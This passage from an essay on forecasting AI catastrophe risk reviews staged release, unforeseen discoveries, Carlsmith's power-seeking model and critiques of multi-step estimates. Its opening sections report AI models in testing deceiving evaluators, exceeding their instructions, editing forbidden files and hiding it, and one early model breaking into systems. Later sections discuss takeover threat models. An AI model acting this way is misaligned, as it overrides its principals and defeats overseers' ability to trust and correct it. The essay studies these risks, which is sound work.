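OpenAI faced that second problem in September. It had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and two more GPT-6 models a couple of weeks later, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected the new model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high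 levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market because the system behaved badly in testing. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such behaviour can keep a system out of more important roles.

### Risks before release

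Developers can use a model internally while withholding it from the public. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard about it. The company was worried that the model might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to get some assurance that this would not happen.

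The review went well but missed some problems. Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had, in rare cases, done things they clearly weren't allowed to do and, in even rarer cases, seemed to hide it. In one test described by FutureSearch, the model found a way to edit files it was not supposed to change and then hid that it had done so. Anthropic still considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by almost every measure. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models, because the rare failures of a more capable model can do more damage.

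OpenAI also found GPT-6.1 Astra's deception before any customer could use the model. Jain said the company wanted to make development safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". A forecast that covers only the period after a model's release leaves out the risk during development.

Staged release can lower an estimate much less if some catastrophes begin before a model is released. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks staged release would prevent half of the catastrophes that begin after release. If all of them begin after release, the estimate falls to 5%. But if four in ten begin during the developer's internal use, staged release would not prevent those, and the estimate falls only to 4% + 0.5 × 6% = 7%. A forecaster who had ignored internal use might have to raise the original 10%.

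Developers' internal use of their models may also become more important. FutureSearch's forecaster expects leading developers to withhold their best models more often, and the public to learn about the most dangerous abilities through leaks. If that happens, slow adoption outside these companies will reveal less about what the best models can do. Developers will still see small failures, but customers, regulators and independent researchers will see fewer of them.

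### Whether the incidents served as warnings

An incident is useful as a warning if someone notices it in time, recognises that it could be part of a larger problem, and changes something as a result. By that standard, GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour was a useful warning, at least about that model. Mythos Preview's hacking skills were also a useful warning, since they led Anthropic to restrict access and give defenders a head start.

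The warnings about Mythos Preview's own behaviour had a less obvious effect. Anthropic wrote in April that its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems. Late in its evaluations, it had also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much. Anthropic found it "alarming" that the world seemed to be moving quickly towards superhuman AI without stronger safety measures across the industry. Yet it released Fable 5 nine weeks later. The new safeguards may have justified the release, but they were mostly a response to the danger of misuse.

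Some warnings came too late to influence decisions about deployment. Anthropic discovered the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 only in August, after it had put Mythos Preview into internal use, given it to outside partners and released Fable 5 to the public.

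## Discoveries that have not been made yet

Forecasters can name safety research, government action and staged release, even if they can't say how each will turn out. A future discovery is harder to include because nobody can name it yet. In 1935, for example, a forecaster estimating the most damage a single bomb could ever do would have had no reason to consider nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered three years later. A limit based on chemical explosives would have been more than a thousand times too low.

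### Popper's argument against predicting history

The philosopher Karl Popper concluded that surprises like this make it impossible to predict the course of history. His targets were thinkers who believed they could find the law by which a society develops. As O'Hear (2024), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, explains, they used this supposed law to justify political action on a large scale. Popper's argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) has two premises and a conclusion:

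1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects what happens in history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

He inferred that no science of history could make predictions the way physics does.

Popper's first premise, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, is hard to dispute. He thought that even people who see ideas as by-products of economic conditions had to accept it. The discovery of nuclear fission alone changed the politics of the following decades.

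He defends the second premise on logical grounds. Anyone who could predict a future theory in full would already have the theory, so it would no longer be a future discovery. A physicist who wrote down the equations of relativity in 1890, for example, would have discovered relativity before Einstein did.

This argument applies to the content of a discovery, but a forecaster may not need to know the content. An insurance company can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, forecasters may be able to predict the number of discoveries in a field, or their combined effect, even if each one is a surprise. The conclusion follows only for events that depend on exactly what people discover.

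Progress in AI can be predictable even when the discoveries behind it are not. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues report in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to match a leading image-recognition system of 2012 by a factor of about three each year. Nobody in 2012 could have listed the improvements responsible, but a forecaster who extended the trend would have done well. Most of the gain came from many small changes, whose combined effect is easier to predict than any one of them. Extending a trend is less reliable for breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because they are too rare to average out.

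Even when a trend is steady, a small error in its estimated rate grows into a large error in a long-range forecast. Alongside the threefold estimate, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of sixfold gains a year for modern models. Over ten years, threefold annual gains compound to about 59,000-fold, and sixfold gains to about 60 million-fold.

### Estimating how often discoveries come

Suppose that discoveries big enough to break a forecaster's model come once a decade on average, at unpredictable times, and that one doesn't make the next more or less likely. The chance of such a discovery in any given month is then about 1 in 120. The chance of getting through the 60 months of a five-year forecast without one is (119/120)⁶⁰, or about 61%. Dividing the time into ever shorter steps leads to a general formula for a period of t years:

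P(no discovery) = e^(−t/10)

At this rate, the chance of going 75 years without such a discovery is 0.06%. A forecaster should expect seven or eight in that time, so a model for 2100 that leaves them out will almost certainly fail, though a model for the next five years probably won't.

The table gives the chance of no model-breaking discovery at other rates.

| Average rate | Over 5 years | Over 25 years | Over 75 years |
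|---|---|---|---|
| Once every 2 years | 8% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Once a decade | 61% | 8% | 0.06% |
| Once every 50 years | 90% | 61% | 22% |

A forecaster who can't choose between the last two rows should average them, which gives 76% over five years and 11% over 75 years. The 11% comes almost entirely from the possibility that such discoveries are rare.

Historical counts give only a rough estimate of the rate. If a historian counted five model-breaking discoveries in the past 50 years, the best guess would be one per decade, but the true rate could easily be between one every 25 years and one every five. The chance that no such discovery would disrupt a five-year forecast would then be between 37% and 82%. Historians would also disagree about what to count, since a discovery that breaks a model of war may not matter to a model of the climate.

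### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a useful test case because critics complained from the start that it left out inventions. The Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business leaders, commissioned the book from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team used World3, a computer model linking population, food, industrial output, pollution, non-renewable resources, and services such as health and education.

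*Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) explains how "business as usual", the best-known of the 12 scenarios in *The Limits to Growth*, leads to collapse. In this scenario, industry grows and uses up resources. The remaining deposits take more and more machinery to extract, so less capital is left for farms, hospitals, schools and new factories. Food, services and industrial output fall, and then population falls too. The sharp decline starts around 2030.

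This scenario kept the model's settings at their late-twentieth-century levels and gave the world a fixed stock of resources. World3 also had no price mechanism. In reality, a shortage of copper makes copper more expensive, which encourages people to recycle it, mine poorer deposits or switch to another metal.

In 1973 critics at the University of Sussex argued that World3 gave too little credit to people's ability to invent solutions to environmental problems. The same year, the economist William Nordhaus attacked the Jay Forrester model that World3 grew out of (Nordhaus, 1973, *World dynamics*). In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), he objected that Forrester's model assumed no increase in the output from a given amount of labour, capital, land and resources, although studies had found that this output had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. Over 75 years, growth at those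 rates multiplies output per unit of input by three to nine.

Nordhaus also objected that scarcity in the model didn't raise prices, lead firms to economise or prompt governments to act. His most striking result, though, came from a factor that the model included but got wrong. Forrester assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, while nearly every study had found the opposite. When Nordhaus took a simplified version of the model and held population steady or let it fall slightly, people became richer than ever before.

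These criticisms don't apply equally to World3. Several of its scenarios assumed much faster technical progress than the historical average. In the 1972 book, even the "comprehensive technology" scenario, with higher crop yields, less pollution and more efficient resource use, ended in decline. Only a scenario that also changed people's priorities, including smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output, avoided decline. Nordhaus admitted that nobody could say how fast technology would have to improve to keep growth going.

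*The Limits to Growth* concluded that growth would stop before 2100 unless people made major changes. Many people think events have already refuted the book, often because they believe it predicted that resources would run out by 1990. Herrington points out that it made no such prediction.

When she compared four scenarios from a later version of World3 with data available in 2019, the two that fitted best were comprehensive technology and a scenario that doubled the stock of resources and ended in a collapse caused by pollution. The fit is respectable for a model with roots in 1972, but it is a weak test of the collapse, which still lay in the future. Even the scenario that fitted worst was often close to the data, and the model's makers had recalibrated the model to two decades of additional data. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) reports that a further update still produced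 a collapse, with higher peaks that came a few years later.

Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, later accepted that fossil fuels were more plentiful than its "business as usual" scenario had assumed. He then expected greenhouse gases, not shortages, to stop growth. The extra fuel that prevents a shortage also adds to pollution, so a forecaster who finds that one danger was exaggerated still has to check how the correction changes the rest of the model.

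The technology scenario also partly answers Popper. The team assumed a rate of improvement and worked out what followed, without needing to know what anyone would invent. A reader who thought the rate was wrong could try another.

### What AI systems discovered in 2026

But the rate of discovery can change abruptly, as it did in mathematics in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year. If the earlier rate had held, the expected number for six months would have been below 0.5, and the chance of 32 would have been practically zero.

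Work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, shows how quickly expert expectations went out of date. In August an unreleased Claude model made progress on a related question. Anthropic said it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

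In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, which the mathematician Tim Santens said he had considered "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis. Anthropic may still have been right about the August techniques, but anyone who took its remark to mean a proof was far off was wrong, since one came within about three months.

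The October proof was part of a release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them.

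That last figure matters because a forecaster needs to know how many problems an AI system failed to solve as well as how many it solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that companies usually announce successes without disclosing failures. They chose 68 difficult problems still open in August and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four systems solved none. The surge is real, but AI systems could not solve hard problems on demand, and a forecaster who looked only at announcements would probably overestimate their success rate.

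In August, eight weeks before the October release, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that AI systems did not seem better than humans at every part of mathematics, because systems that fast would otherwise have produced many more results (Gowers, 2026, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*).

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, rose just as quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. This is a change in ability rather than a discovery, but it matters for the same reason. A forecast that assumed AI's reasoning would stay at its March level would have been badly outdated by the end of the year.

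A model is likely to fail much sooner if the rate of discovery is rising. If model-breaking discoveries happen at a constant rate of one a decade, the chance of going five years without one is 61%. If the rate starts there but doubles every two years, the chance falls to 26%. Mathematics may have sped up far more than other fields, though, because a computer can check a proof in hours, while a new drug has to go through trials on people.

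Most discoveries also don't invalidate a model of AI risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expected the ideas behind them to lead to some practical uses (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A forecaster would be wrong to count all 372 as reasons to change an estimate of extinction risk.

The discovery two months later had much more obvious consequences. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in part of the cryptography that keeps online data secure. These flaws come from the mathematics itself, so they "have always existed". They are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

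A risk model that treated this cryptography as secure was therefore wrong even before anyone knew it. This matters for AI because encryption helps protect private messages and valuable files, including AI models.

### Discoveries can raise or lower the risk

The cryptographic weaknesses could help attackers read secrets or help defenders replace a vulnerable system before anyone exploits it. Who benefits more depends on timing. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first, withheld their methods and moved their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. If other laboratories take a year to find the same weaknesses, many defenders will have had time to switch. If a hostile government found them last year, defenders have no head start. Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied.

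Software flaws raise the same problem. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system from OpenAI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. The list helps defenders once they install the patches, but until then it would be just as useful to an attacker.

A discovery about AI itself can also reduce the risk in one way and increase it in another. More efficient training lets a safety researcher run more experiments on the same budget, but it also reduces the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, which makes a treaty like Barnett's harder to enforce. Some discoveries mostly do one or the other. Anthropic found that training a model to give ethical advice made it less likely to blackmail people in tests. This mainly helped safety, though it could also encourage a developer to move faster.

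Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI systems often gain new abilities sooner than experts expect, so safety measures lag. If they are right, helpful discoveries may come too late even if they are as common as harmful ones. The December announcement is a small counterexample, because the companies that found the weaknesses gave defenders a chance to act first.

Suppose every discovery that breaks the forecaster's model either doubles the yearly risk or halves it, with equal chances. If such discoveries come once a decade on average, there is a 91% chance of no more than one in five years, so the original figure will probably still be within a factor of two. Over 75 years there might be seven. In that case, there is a 45% chance that the yearly risk ends up at least eight times higher or lower than the original figure. The forecaster would be foolish to trust that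 figure over 75 years, even with no reason to think the risk more likely to rise than fall.

### What a forecaster could have allowed for in 2022

Nobody in the 2022 tournament could have described the proof of the Riemann hypothesis or the weaknesses in internet cryptography, but people had already thought of some of the right categories. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago, computer scientists who were sceptical about AI takeover said they expected to see warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, or AI systems solving the most famous problems in mathematics. A forecaster could have put a probability and a date on each of these signs, but would still have needed a catch-all category for other surprises.

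Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had also allowed for AI speeding up research, giving an 80% chance that model-breaking discoveries would continue at one a decade and a 20% chance that AI would raise the rate to one a year. The chance of no such discovery in five years would have been 0.8 × 61% + 0.2 × 0.7%, or 49%. That isn't far below the 61% for a steady rate of one a decade, so allowing for faster research would hardly have changed the forecast at first.

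Its value would have come later. If three model-breaking discoveries then arrived within four years, the forecaster could compare how well each rate explained them. The chance of exactly three is 0.7% at the slow rate and 19.5% at the fast one. Combining these with the starting probabilities gives:

P(fast rate) = (0.2 × 19.5%) ÷ (0.2 × 19.5% + 0.8 × 0.7%) ≈ 87%

Somebody who had left out the fast rate would have gone on treating each discovery as a strange coincidence.

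The best preparation for the weaknesses that AI found in cryptography didn't depend on predicting them. In July 2022 the US standards agency NIST chose its first post-quantum algorithms because experts feared that quantum computers would eventually break the older ones. A forecaster could reasonably have included a failure of widely used encryption in a forecast but expected a quantum computer to cause it. The new algorithms also help against the weaknesses AI found because they rely on different mathematics. That was partly luck, since AI could have found a flaw in the new algorithms instead.

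## Whether the gaps make estimates too high or too low

Accounting for some of the missing processes would lower an estimate and accounting for others would raise it, so whether a forecast is too high or too low depends on which ones it leaves out. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a good forecast to test because it gives every step of its reasoning and a probability for each. It covers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend permanently take power from humanity, and puts the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5%.

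### Carlsmith's six steps

The forecast is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. The table calls them "powerful planning systems".

| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
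| People can build powerful planning systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
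| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was not certain of the incentives because collections of specialised tools might do most jobs just as well. He gave the final step 95% rather than 100% because a future run by AI systems might conceivably be good.

Safety work affects the step about how hard safe systems are to build. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that they would be much harder to build than unsafe systems that people would still want to use. This was partly because tests should reveal many problems before release, and because companies would risk lawsuits and regulation by releasing a system they didn't trust. The next step is that unsafe systems cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Here he allowed for warnings, since he expected people to see a good number of smaller failures first.

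Carlsmith imagined people correcting AI systems as the systems' power grew, through product recalls, new laws, international agreements and, after a frightening enough failure, worldwide bans. He thought correction could still fail if AI improved very quickly or if safe systems cost too much to compete. A system might also behave well for years after its release because rebelling was not yet worth the risk.

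The probabilities of the last three steps multiply to about 25%. So even if people have powerful planning systems, want to use them and find safe ones much harder to build, Carlsmith gave humanity a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe. His estimate includes the effects of safety work and government action, though a critic may think he gave them too little weight.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. He had told Soares that he was thinking of raising the probability that a trillion dollars of damage from AI would escalate to a complete loss of control, since a world where AI does that much damage is more likely to be one where people lose control entirely. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would alone bring the total to 10.3%.

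### Missing safeguards and missing routes

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, which means that every step has to happen. In a disjunctive model, any one of several routes is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that a catastrophe in a conjunctive model can't be more likely than its least likely step, while in a disjunctive model it is at least as likely as the likeliest route. Real dangers usually combine the two. If a catastrophe happens when A and B both occur, or when C occurs, and the two routes are independent, then:

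P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − P(A and B)) × (1 − P(C))

Suppose Carlsmith left out a safeguard, such as an international inspection scheme, that would fail to stop the catastrophe 70% of the time. Adding it would lower his estimate from 5.1% to about 3.6% (5.1% × 0.7).

Suppose instead that he left out a separate route, such as people gradually losing their influence to AI systems that never rebel, with a 5% chance of happening. If the two routes are independent, the estimate rises to 1 − 0.9486 × 0.95 = 9.9%. If they never happened together, it would be 10.1%. If the extra route happened only when the original one did, it would add nothing.

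If he left out both, and inspections do nothing about the gradual route, the total is 8.4%. Even a perfect inspection scheme would leave 5%, because it works against only one route. If the scheme worked equally well against both routes, the total would be 7%. A forecaster who adds a safeguard therefore needs to check how many routes it covers.

Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound. He would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that skip one of his steps, such as when someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity or releases one by accident. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up exactly half, that risk would be about 10%. He didn't present his figure as an estimate of all existential risk from AI, and it is too low as one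 because it excludes catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI, such as people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think breaking a forecast into many steps makes the answer too low even if no route is missing. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky blames three common mistakes. Forecasters don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, they forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%. With enough steps, these mistakes can make almost anything look unlikely.

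His example is Nate Silver's forecast that Trump had a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which divided the race into six stages. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's estimates of 50% for each of the other two implied a 25% chance of winning. Prediction markets gave Trump 74%, which is about the result of assigning 90% to one remaining stage and 80% to the other. Those estimates would have sounded overconfident in advance.

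In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares worried that Carlsmith had made the same kind of error. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain might put about 50% on every step, whatever the subject. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between the two.

Small errors add up if they are all in the same direction. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points would make the product 12%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%.

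Carlsmith had also tried a version with only three steps, and Soares put his own numbers on it.

| Step by 2070, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful planning systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

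The number of steps explains little of this gap. Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions, though he admitted this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in six steps. When Soares quickly put numbers on the six-step version, he got 69%. Splitting the forecast further lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though he was watching for the problem, but it was still far above Carlsmith's.

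Their biggest disagreement is about what happens once unsafe systems are in use. Soares's figure for that step is almost five times Carlsmith's. The gap is smaller for how hard it is to build safe systems (less than three times) and for whether powerful systems arrive (1.3 times). Soares expected few warnings in which AI did a trillion dollars of damage, because he thought a system able to do that would be close to being able to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He called COVID a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still would not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

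Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling. But he thought that if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, countries would ban research and might threaten to bomb each other's data centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds, but he doubted that an AI system would be able to kill 50 million people but not more.

### Which side gets the chain

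Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe, but not survival, depend on a chain of events. One could instead assume that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Soares's illustration gives these conditions chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival 22.5% likely and catastrophe 77.5% likely. He used these numbers, which were not his own estimates, to show that equally moderate ones can produce a very high risk.

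Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. They might have only ten years but find the problem easy. If people have a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the total chance of survival rises to 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5% ≈ 46%. Assuming that survival requires every condition can therefore overstate the danger, just as assuming that catastrophe requires every step can understate it.

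Eli Lifland, another reviewer, similarly thought that framing the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, instead of as reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely, might have biased both Carlsmith and his readers towards low estimates (*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*).

### In defence of multiplying

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith gave the example of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone who estimates that chance without multiplying will probably get it badly wrong. He thought the skill lay in finding the steps an event really requires and identifying any cause they share. For example, someone forecasting Trump's nomination could have directly estimated the probability that Trump was a very effective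 campaigner.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors will be able to revive people frozen after death. Kaufman defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had already made each probability depend on the earlier steps, and he conceded that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row. But businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each stage, which he said works much better than guessing the final share directly.

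A forecaster in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft added that good forecasters often split questions into steps this way, though usually fewer than six. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and thinking through the steps lowers their estimates. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) also mentions a complaint opposite to Yudkowsky's, that people allegedly fail to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events.

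Disjunctive models can go wrong too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to catastrophe makes the combined probability far too high. If someone gives each of ten independent routes a 10% chance when the true figure is 3%, the combined probability comes to 65% instead of 26%. This error is hard to notice when someone says only that there are "many ways it could go wrong" without giving a figure for each.

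The multiple-stage objection is therefore a good reason to suspect that long chains give low answers, and Carlsmith's revision went in the direction Soares wanted. But the objection can't show that 77% is closer to the truth than 5%. Which is closer depends on the individual probabilities, especially the chance that people could contain a dangerous system.

### *Dissolving AI Risk*

A conjunctive model can also give a low estimate because of how a forecaster handles uncertainty about the steps. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay competition, estimated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that human-level AI is invented. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking six questions based on Carlsmith's steps. The average answers ranged from 57%, for whether an AI system that could do a lot of damage would go on to disempower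 humanity, to 97%, for whether people would have strong incentives to build such AI. Multiplying the six averages gave 18.7%.

The author thought this hid how much the answers varied. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans have seen no sign of aliens. A computer picked one person's answer to each question at random, for example Anna's for incentives and Ben's for alignment, and multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times, and slightly more than half of the results were below 3%.

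Low answers affect a product more than high ones. Five answers of 60% multiply to about 8%. Replacing one of them with 10% cuts the result to 1.3%, and then replacing another with 100% raises it only to 2.2%. The argument is therefore right that if people are very unsure about several steps that all have to happen, there may be a good chance that the true risk is low, even if the average risk is not.

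The 1.6%, however, depends on the type of average. The author converted each of the 5,000 results to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and approximated their geometric mean, which is the 5,000th root of all the odds multiplied together. The ordinary average of the same results was 9.7%, six times as high.

For example, suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%, and the ordinary average gives about 10%. If 1,000 planets faced a 0.1% risk and another 1,000 faced a 20% risk, we would expect a catastrophe on one planet in the first group and 200 in the second, or about 10% of all the planets.

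If the 5,000 results represent different worlds we might live in, the ordinary average is the right one for the overall risk. About 5% of the results had a risk of at least 50%, and these add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average, which is already more than 1.6%. The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining several people's estimates of the same event, where it has done well in some tests. The author had only a weak preference for it and cared more about the spread of the results.

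The random mixing also lowered the estimate, because it separated answers that came from the same person. If an optimist gives each of two steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each a 90% chance, their estimates for both steps happening are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. If a computer mixes their answers, half of the combinations pair one person's 10% with the other's 90%, and the average falls to 25%.

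The author checked how much this mattered in his survey. Together with the original results, that gives several estimates from the same 42 people:

| How to combine the answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Mix different people's answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
| Keep each person's answers together, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
| Mix different people's answers, then take the ordinary average | 9.7% |
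| Keep each person's answers together, then take the ordinary average | 17.3% |
| Ask people for the overall risk directly, then average | 23.2% |

Keeping each person's answers together makes more sense if people who doubt one step have reasons to doubt the others than if they are simply optimistic about everything. The survey can't show which is true, but the choice of average alone changes the result by a factor of six or more.

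Averaging the results can't correct for a factor the model left out. The computer could draw only from answers to the six questions, so if the model omitted a safeguard or a route to catastrophe, all 5,000 results omitted it too.

The author recognised this limit and gave an example. The model treats AI as a single system that people either contain or don't, although containing one system doesn't mean they will contain the next. If each of ten systems independently carried a 1.6% risk, the total risk would be 15%. He hoped to address uncertainty about the model's structure in a separate essay.

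### Sorting the omissions

Restoring a missing process can lower the risk, raise it or do either.

| Missing from the model | Effect of adding it | What could change the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods that work on stronger systems | Lowers the risk | Developers may respond by moving faster |
| Defences against engineered diseases | Lowers the risk | People may not install them in time |
| Release in stages | Lowers the risk | The harm may start inside the developer |
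| Gradual loss of human influence | Raises the risk | People may notice and resist early enough |
| Racing between rivals | Raises the risk | Rivals may agree to inspections |
| A flaw shared by several AI systems | Raises the risk | People may find it before the systems become dangerous |
| Government action | Could do either | Governments may restrain developers or remove their limits |
| Several powerful AI systems | Could do either | One safe system may be enough to stop the rest, or one dangerous system enough to cause disaster |
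| New discoveries | Could do either | Attackers or defenders may benefit first |

Counting the rows wouldn't show whether a forecast is too high or too low, because one large effect can outweigh several small ones. A forecaster may also have already allowed for some of these effects.

The direction of the error also depends on how high the estimate was. Adding the inspection scheme and the gradual route together raised Carlsmith's 5.1% to 8.4%. The inspection scheme alone would lower Soares's 77% to 54%, and the gradual route alone would raise it only to 78%. Together they would lower it to 56%, so the same two omissions would make Carlsmith's estimate too low and Soares's too high.

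With these figures, the two corrections cancel out for an estimate of about 15%, raise lower estimates and reduce higher ones. The 15% depends on the figures chosen, since a stronger safeguard would lower it and a likelier extra route would raise it. But a low estimate can't fall by many percentage points, while a missing route could add a lot. A very high estimate has little room to rise, so missing safeguards matter more than missing routes.

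A sceptic could reply that the failure rates of independent safeguards also multiply, so three that each fail 30% of the time would cut Carlsmith's 5.1% to 0.14%. The argument is good if the safeguards work against nearly every route to catastrophe, including routes nobody has listed. If they work against only one, a separate route with a 5% chance would keep the total above 5%.

The claim that gaps mostly exaggerate the risk is therefore not true of forecasts in general. It is most convincing for very high estimates and for disaster scenarios in which nobody builds defences or reacts in time. It is much weaker for a low estimate based on a single chain of steps, especially one like Carlsmith's that already allows for safety work and human correction. The missing routes and the links between steps give more reason to raise such an estimate than to lower it.

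## How to allow for the model being wrong

Every model leaves something out, but a forecaster can roughly allow for all the omissions at once by estimating how likely the model is to be wrong and how high the risk would be if it were.

### The correction for model error

Any calculation of a risk assumes that its own reasoning is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. A catastrophe could happen whether the reasoning is sound or not, so its total probability has two parts:

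P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and sound) + P(catastrophe and unsound)

Each part is the chance of being in that situation multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe once there:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if unsound) × P(unsound)

P(catastrophe if sound) is the model's estimate, and P(sound) is the forecaster's confidence that the model is sound. P(catastrophe if unsound) is the estimate the forecaster would use if the model turned out to be unsound.

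Suppose a model's estimate of the risk is 0.4%, the forecaster is 70% confident in the model, and the fallback estimate, for use if the model is wrong, is 5%. The corrected risk is 0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.8%. If the model's estimate had been 50%, the corrected risk would be 36.5%.

| Model's answer | 70% trust, 5% fallback | 70% trust, 20% fallback | 90% trust, 20% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.8% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
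| 5% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 36.5% | 41% | 47% |

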